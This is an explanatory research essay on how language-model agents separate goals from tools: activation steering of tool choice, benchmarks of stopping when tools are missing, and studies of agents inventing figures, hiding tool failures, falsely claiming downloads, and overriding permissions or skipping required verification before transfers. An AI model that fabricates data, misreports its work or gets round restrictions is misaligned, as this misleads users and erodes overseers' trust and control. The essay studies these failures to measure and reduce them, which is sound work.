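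The model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Like the key without a door, "green" was a subgoal that no longer served the whole end. The injection may have been strong enough to override the rhyme, but the result shows that the planned word can steer the line by itself, without any check that it still rhymes.

### Planned rhymes in other models

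Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and outside researchers can't inspect it. Several groups have since looked for planned rhymes in models they can inspect.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model from each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line used the other rhyme in 63 per cent of samples when they did this at the most effective layer, though with only five pairs of prompts the true rate could be anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. The swap had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

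In those other models, copying activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. They apparently kept attending to that word as they wrote, so they didn't need a plan at the line break. An agent that rereads the user's request at every step does something similar. Probing alone would have made all three of the largest models appear to plan in the same way.

The evidence from smaller models is weaker than it first looked. Jacopin repeated the suppression and injection on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that the intervention worked only at the last token before the rhyme, whereas in Anthropic's experiment it worked only at the line break. A correction from July 2026 adds that changing the line break had no effect in Jacopin's experiment. Since the model had only the final word left to write, these results show that researchers can change which word it writes next, but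 not that it had planned the word in advance.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word causes both the word and the earlier text that prepares for it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and removing the features for "accountant" can change the "an". The paper reports planning by this standard in some simple cases, but even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that other models have planning mechanisms similar to Haiku's, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as planning.

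The stricter standard is useful for agents too. If an agent's subgoal is to find the ticker symbol, changing its representation of that subgoal should change both what it looks for and the steps it takes to find it.

### Switching tools from the inside

The closest work on agents changes which tool a model calls. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over two or three requests that needed the same tool, which gave them a *tool vector*. To move the model from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference between the two vectors just before it wrote its call:

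h′ = h + α(v_b − v_a).

Here h is the model's activation, v_a and v_b are the tool vectors, and α scales the change. With a list of 15 tools, the change switched the call to the chosen tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size rarely did.

The new tool calls often kept the original request. When Wu and colleagues switched a question about the weather in Tokyo from the weather tool to a search tool, the model searched for "weather in Tokyo". When they switched a translation request to a calculator, the model entered a command to translate "hello" into French. The model seems to have kept the end and pursued it with whichever tool it was switched to, even a calculator, which can't translate.

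But this doesn't show that the model represented the end separately in its activations. In the main experiment, changing the activations affected only the first token of the tool's name. The model then wrote the rest of the call with the request still in its prompt. Giving the model the new tool's name without changing its activations had a similar effect.

The tool vectors also mix ends with means. Every request used to build the weather tool's vector came from a user who wanted to know the weather, so the vector could represent the tool, the user's goal or both. Wu and colleagues found that software given only the wording of a request could identify the right tool about as well as the model's activations could. They could also switch the model between tools for a single airline's customer service, though in only about half of cases, so the topic can't be the whole explanation. The method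 failed completely on near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. This seriously limits its use for studying substitution, because substitutes are often near-synonyms.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) separates the decision to use a tool from the choice of which one. A single change to the activations moved five models from almost never calling a tool to almost always calling one, and they still mostly chose tools that suited the task. It may be possible to change an agent's end in a similar way, but Wu and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their method in an agent that takes many steps.

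### Changing the end inside the model

The most informative experiment would change a model's representation of the end and test whether the model then accepts different substitutes. The share-price task with the auditor could be used for this. When `get_price_eur` fails, the first user, who needs a live price, should get `quick_quote`, and the auditor should get the dated dollar price and exchange rate.

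The tester would first collect activations from requests for current information and requests for traceable information. These requests should concern subjects other than share prices, such as train times and fuel prices, and involve different tools. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's then gives a direction that represents the change of end and can't include the names of the share-price tools. Wu and colleagues' vectors don't separate the end from the tool because each tool always served the same kind of request.

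The tester would then give the agent the first user's request and add this direction to its activations. To find the whole set of substitutes that the agent accepts, and not just its favorite, the tester would offer each one in a separate copy of the run. If the model represents the end separately, we would expect the following results:

| Change to the activations | While `get_price_eur` works | After it fails |
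|---|---|---|
| None | Uses it | Accepts only `quick_quote` |
| Toward a traceable figure | Uses it | Accepts only the dated pair |
| Toward calling the dated tools | May abandon it | Accepts the dated pair, and perhaps `quick_quote` too |
| Random, of the same size | Uses it | Accepts only `quick_quote` |

The column for the working tool is a control, because `get_price_eur` serves both ends and changing the end shouldn't affect its use. If the agent drops it for the dated pair while it still works, the change has probably made those tools more attractive rather than altered what the agent is trying to achieve. The tester could also add tools the agent has never seen, some with sources and some without. A general representation of the end should affect the agent's choice among these too.

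The change might also have no effect on which substitute the agent accepts, perhaps because the original request is still in the prompt and the model rereads it. The tester could then ask the agent, with the same change in place, what the user needs. If the agent describes a traceable figure but still accepts only `quick_quote`, the change affected how the model describes the goal but not how it picks a substitute. If the agent still describes a current price, the change probably didn't alter the model's representation of the end. Copying a single layer in the maze may have failed for the same reason.

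## What agents do when no equivalent means is left

A tester can also disable every means in the equivalence class, so that the agent can't reach the end. The agent should then stop and report what is missing. ToolMaze and Bench2Robust both include such tasks, which work as a control for substitution tests. Suppose one agent is trying to find the true share price and another only needs a number for its answer. They will behave alike while a second price tool still works, but when no source is left, only the second agent can still give a price, by making one up.

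A test with only impossible tasks would reward an agent that always gives up. The tester therefore needs a possible and an impossible version of each task, and should give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that can't tell the versions apart, and attempts either one with probability p, gets both right with probability at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 25 per cent.

### Tools missing from the start

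*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fail-TaLMs, a benchmark based on 906 real online tools in 21 categories, including games, finance and science. GPT-4o wrote requests that needed these tools, and people checked them. For 575 requests, the researchers removed a necessary tool from the list shown to the model and left the others. No tool returned an error, so a model could notice the missing tool only by comparing the request with the list.

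In 261 of these requests, a person could easily do the missing tool's job, such as telling a joke or adding 1 and 1. The models could often do these jobs too, so an equivalent means remained. The other 314 requests needed tools such as a rocket simulator, so they come closer to testing what models do when no equivalent means is left. GPT-4o passed 44 per cent of the first group and 11 per cent of the second.

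Treviño and colleagues asked the models whether they had the right tools, to test whether they noticed that one was missing. Both "no" and "I don't know" counted as noticing. In the hard group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed in 85 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 9 per cent and Qwen-72B in 5 per cent. When no tool was missing, Claude recognized that it had the right tools in 94 per cent of cases, so it wasn't simply doubtful about everything. But it rarely chose to stop, although the models knew that answering "no" would skip the task. Claude answered "no" in only 9 per cent of the hard cases, and "I don't know" in the other cases counted as noticing.

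In another condition, the model could ask a person for help as if calling a tool. This raised Claude's pass rate from 31 to 61 per cent when the user had left a detail out of the request. When a tool was missing, Claude's pass rate stayed at 25 per cent and GPT-4o's at 28. We would expect this in the hard group, where the person can't do the tool's job either. In the easy group, a person could replace the tool by doing the sum, but Claude's pass rate rose only from 41 to 43 per cent. It asked for help in 19 per cent of those cases, compared with 61 per cent when a detail was missing. These 2024 models seem to have used a person to supply missing details more readily than to replace a tool.

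### Knowing when to stop looking

In Hell or High Water, Wang and colleagues made the task impossible by giving agents only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up before it ran out of turns, while Qwen2.5 generally failed to identify the task as unsolvable. The paper's introduction instead describes the right functions as present but returning errors, which would give an agent a clearer reason to stop.

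A long search doesn't show that an agent has the wrong end. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a suitable function exists, and that each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding it if it does. After n failed searches, the probability that it exists is

0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1).

This is about 60 per cent after five searches and 20 per cent after ten. An agent with more confidence in the library should search for longer, and one that has been promised a solution, as in PlanBench-XL, has no such reason to stop. Searching until the turns run out wastes time, but the agent has at least not presented something else as the answer.

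### Finding out partway through

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two versions of each task differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Two of the benchmark's eight reasons to stop are that a necessary tool is missing from the tool list and that one fails during the task.

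Averaged over the models, agents got both versions right in 67 per cent of pairs with a missing tool and 56 per cent of pairs with a failing one. Most of this gap comes from trouble with the possible versions. In pairs where a model completed the possible version, it stopped correctly in 78 per cent of cases with a missing tool and 76 per cent with a failing one, so agents had only slightly more trouble stopping when they discovered the problem partway through.

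The averages hide large differences between models:

| Stopped correctly, among pairs whose possible version the model completed | Tool missing from the list | Tool fails during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 31% |
| Average of 17 models | 78% | 76% |

GPT-5.1 may stop only after an error, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to detect when a tool is missing but often continues after an error. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 pairs, each run once, so small differences mean little.

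Across all eight reasons, agents delivered something in 19.7 per cent of the runs in which they should have stopped. In another 17.8 per cent, they held back but didn't tell the user they were stopping, which the benchmark also counts as a failure. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it.

A model was no more likely to stop on the impossible version of a task when it could complete the possible version. The correlation between the two, calculated within each model, averaged −0.10. A high score on ordinary substitution tasks is therefore weak evidence of what the same agent will do when no substitute is left.

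### Invented data as a false substitute

Suppose a user asks for a report on three investments, with each one's current value in euros and the total. The agent finds that the Apple shares are worth 8,800 euros and a bond is worth 5,000. The only source for the third investment, a private fund, returns an error on every call. The agent writes "6,100 euros" for the fund and gives a total of 19,900.

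If the fund is worth 4,300 euros, the true total is 18,100, so the reported total is about 10 per cent too high. The report doesn't show which figure is wrong.

| What the agent writes for the fund | Produces a complete report? | Reports the true figures? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented 6,100 euros | Yes | No |
| Last quarter's value, without a date | Yes | No |
| Last quarter's value, with its date | Yes, if the user accepts an old figure | No, but it doesn't mislead |
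| "Unavailable", and no total | No | No, but it doesn't mislead |

When an agent's data source fails, inventing a figure is functionally equivalent to looking it up if the end is to produce a complete report. If the end is to report the true figures, no equivalent means is left, because even a lucky guess doesn't count. While the source worked, looking up the figure served both ends, so an ordinary run couldn't distinguish between them. Inventing the figure shows that the agent's behavior served completeness over truth, but not that the agent represents completeness as its goal.

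### How often agents invent results

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) defines two ways an agent can misreport a failure. *False success* is an unsupported claim that an action or task succeeded, and *fabricated detail* is specific content that would require evidence the model never received. The invented fund value is a fabricated detail.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that never returned a usable value. In one example, the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". An honest model would report that the value was unreadable, while one that fabricates might give a balance of $4,182.30.

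When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers in 172 tasks. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, between 3.5 and 45.3 per cent of its answers were dishonest, depending on what was wrong with the value. The rate was highest when the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]". However, Sethi and colleagues also count an answer as fabrication if it only repeats the unusable value. Telling a user that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is unhelpful, but it would mislead few people.

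Partial data can mislead an agent in the same way. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made the same tool calls fail in different ways. Four agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 per cent when it returned a notice that the data were unavailable. In one run, an agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the correct figure was 48,750. An agent that doesn't know rows are missing may still be trying to find the true total. The tasks also left another way to get the answer, so they test whether agents can recover from a failure as well as whether they are honest about it.

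An agent may also answer from memory. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on real online data services, and one model whose search returned nothing told the user that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Overall, agents made up a figure in 12 per cent of silent failures, though most responses were suitably cautious.

Agents don't always disclose a tool failure they know about, although Sethi and colleagues' result for clear errors might suggest that they do. In one set of tasks in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents had to answer questions from an attached file, but none of the tools for reading it worked. The share of answers that disclosed neither the failure nor another source ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. In another set, the agent couldn't open the right file, but a readable file with a similar name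 was in the same folder. GLM-4.5 answered from the second file without saying so in 90 per cent of cases. Some agents that had no download tool wrote a file themselves and reported that they had downloaded it.

The form of the task may explain part of this difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value. Guo and colleagues sometimes required a multiple-choice answer or followed an impossible download with a second task, and they found that strict output formats and several tasks in a row made concealment much more common. An agent that has to fill in a report faces similar pressure.

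Anthropic has examined related behavior in its own models. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on misrepresenting tool results. In the later card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly more honest in agent tasks and much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and failing to mention a flaw in code isn't the same as inventing data.

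### Innocent explanations

Guo and colleagues call this behavior deception. Their definition covers any final report that makes a task look successful when the record of the run shows that it failed. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, and an agent can meet it for several innocent reasons.

The instructions may be ambiguous. Someone who asks for a sample report wants invented figures, and "fill in every field" could reasonably mean that an estimate is better than a blank. The software around the model can add to the pressure. Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Guo and colleagues ran their agents in one such framework, Smolagents, whose prompt includes an instruction not to give up.

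Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. Telling the model to check the value, without giving it a named way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.54 per cent. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked an accepted alternative to answering. They may be right, and their conclusion fits the ToolMaze finding that a hint about failures helped agents stop more than it helped them switch. But the more successful instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including redacted values and unreadable text, which may explain part of the difference.

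A prompt can't help an agent be honest about a fault it hasn't noticed. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, false answers after a denied permission fell from 15 to 6 per cent, but false answers with partial data stayed at about 40 per cent.

The agent may also have used a labelled placeholder. Guo and colleagues count this as honest, even if the label appears only in the file the agent created. In the investment report, "6,100 euros (assumed)" would be honest, but the total needs the same label because it includes the assumed figure. A tester should therefore check both the finished file and the agent's final message.

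Finally, training may have rewarded finished answers. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an answer it accepts, takes away c points for one it rejects, and gives 0 for stopping. If the grader accepts an invented answer with probability p, inventing one earns more on average than stopping when

p > c / (1 + c).

If rejected answers carry no penalty, inventing an answer is worthwhile whenever there is any chance the grader will accept it. A penalty of 1 point would make invention worthwhile only if the grader accepted more than half of the invented answers. A model trained this way could learn to fill gaps without intending to deceive the user, but its behavior would still be aimed at producing acceptable answers rather than finding the true figures.

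A tester can separate some of these explanations by repeating the investment task with an instruction to write "unavailable" for any value the agent can't obtain. If the agent stops inventing values, the original request was probably ambiguous or put too much pressure on it to finish. If it continues after both this instruction and a clear error, ambiguity is no longer a good explanation, but a habit from training could still be one.

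### Broken or withheld

In most of the cases so far, the means was broken or missing by accident. When someone withholds a means on purpose, that person may not want the agent to reach the result at all.

In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had exceeded their authorized scope.

Kaynar and colleagues' experiments show how scoring can blur the distinction between repairing an environment and violating a restriction. In 24 tasks, the operating system denied the agent access to a file. DeepSeek-V4 recovered in 81.9 per cent of runs when the researchers let it change the file's permissions, and in 9.7 per cent when it couldn't. The researchers treat changing the permissions as a repair, which is fair if someone locked the file by mistake. If an administrator had locked it to keep the agent out, the same change would be a violation but would earn the same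 score.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark case in which Claude Opus 4.7 substituted another tool for the verification tool that the task required. The other tool may return similar information, but it isn't equivalent if the user's rules require that particular check. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made simulated transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the required verification tool was missing.

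This is why permission is one of the limits in the definition of equivalence. Without it, the tester can't tell whether a task is a substitution test or an impossible one. Suppose a tool is withheld and the only other working route is forbidden. In 100 runs, one agent stops 90 times and uses the forbidden route 10 times, while another stops 20 times and uses it 80 times. The agents score 10 and 80 if the tester ignores permission, but 90 and 20 if the tester includes it, which reverses their ranking.

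The tester also has to specify whether the restriction covers a tool or the information it provides. A user who isn't allowed to use a paid price feed may still read the same price on a public web page, but if the price itself is confidential, the user may not get it from any source. An error such as "Forbidden" doesn't show which restriction applies, so the agent needs the rule in its instructions or a person it can ask.

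A paired test could give an agent `get_price_eur` and a second price tool that still works. In one version, the first tool fails because its supplier has closed, and the agent may use any other source. In the other, the first tool denies access, and the instructions forbid showing this user the price, whatever the source. The agent should switch tools in the first version and stop or ask in the second. If it switches in both, it may well represent the end separately from the means, but it doesn't treat permission as a limit on how it reaches that end.
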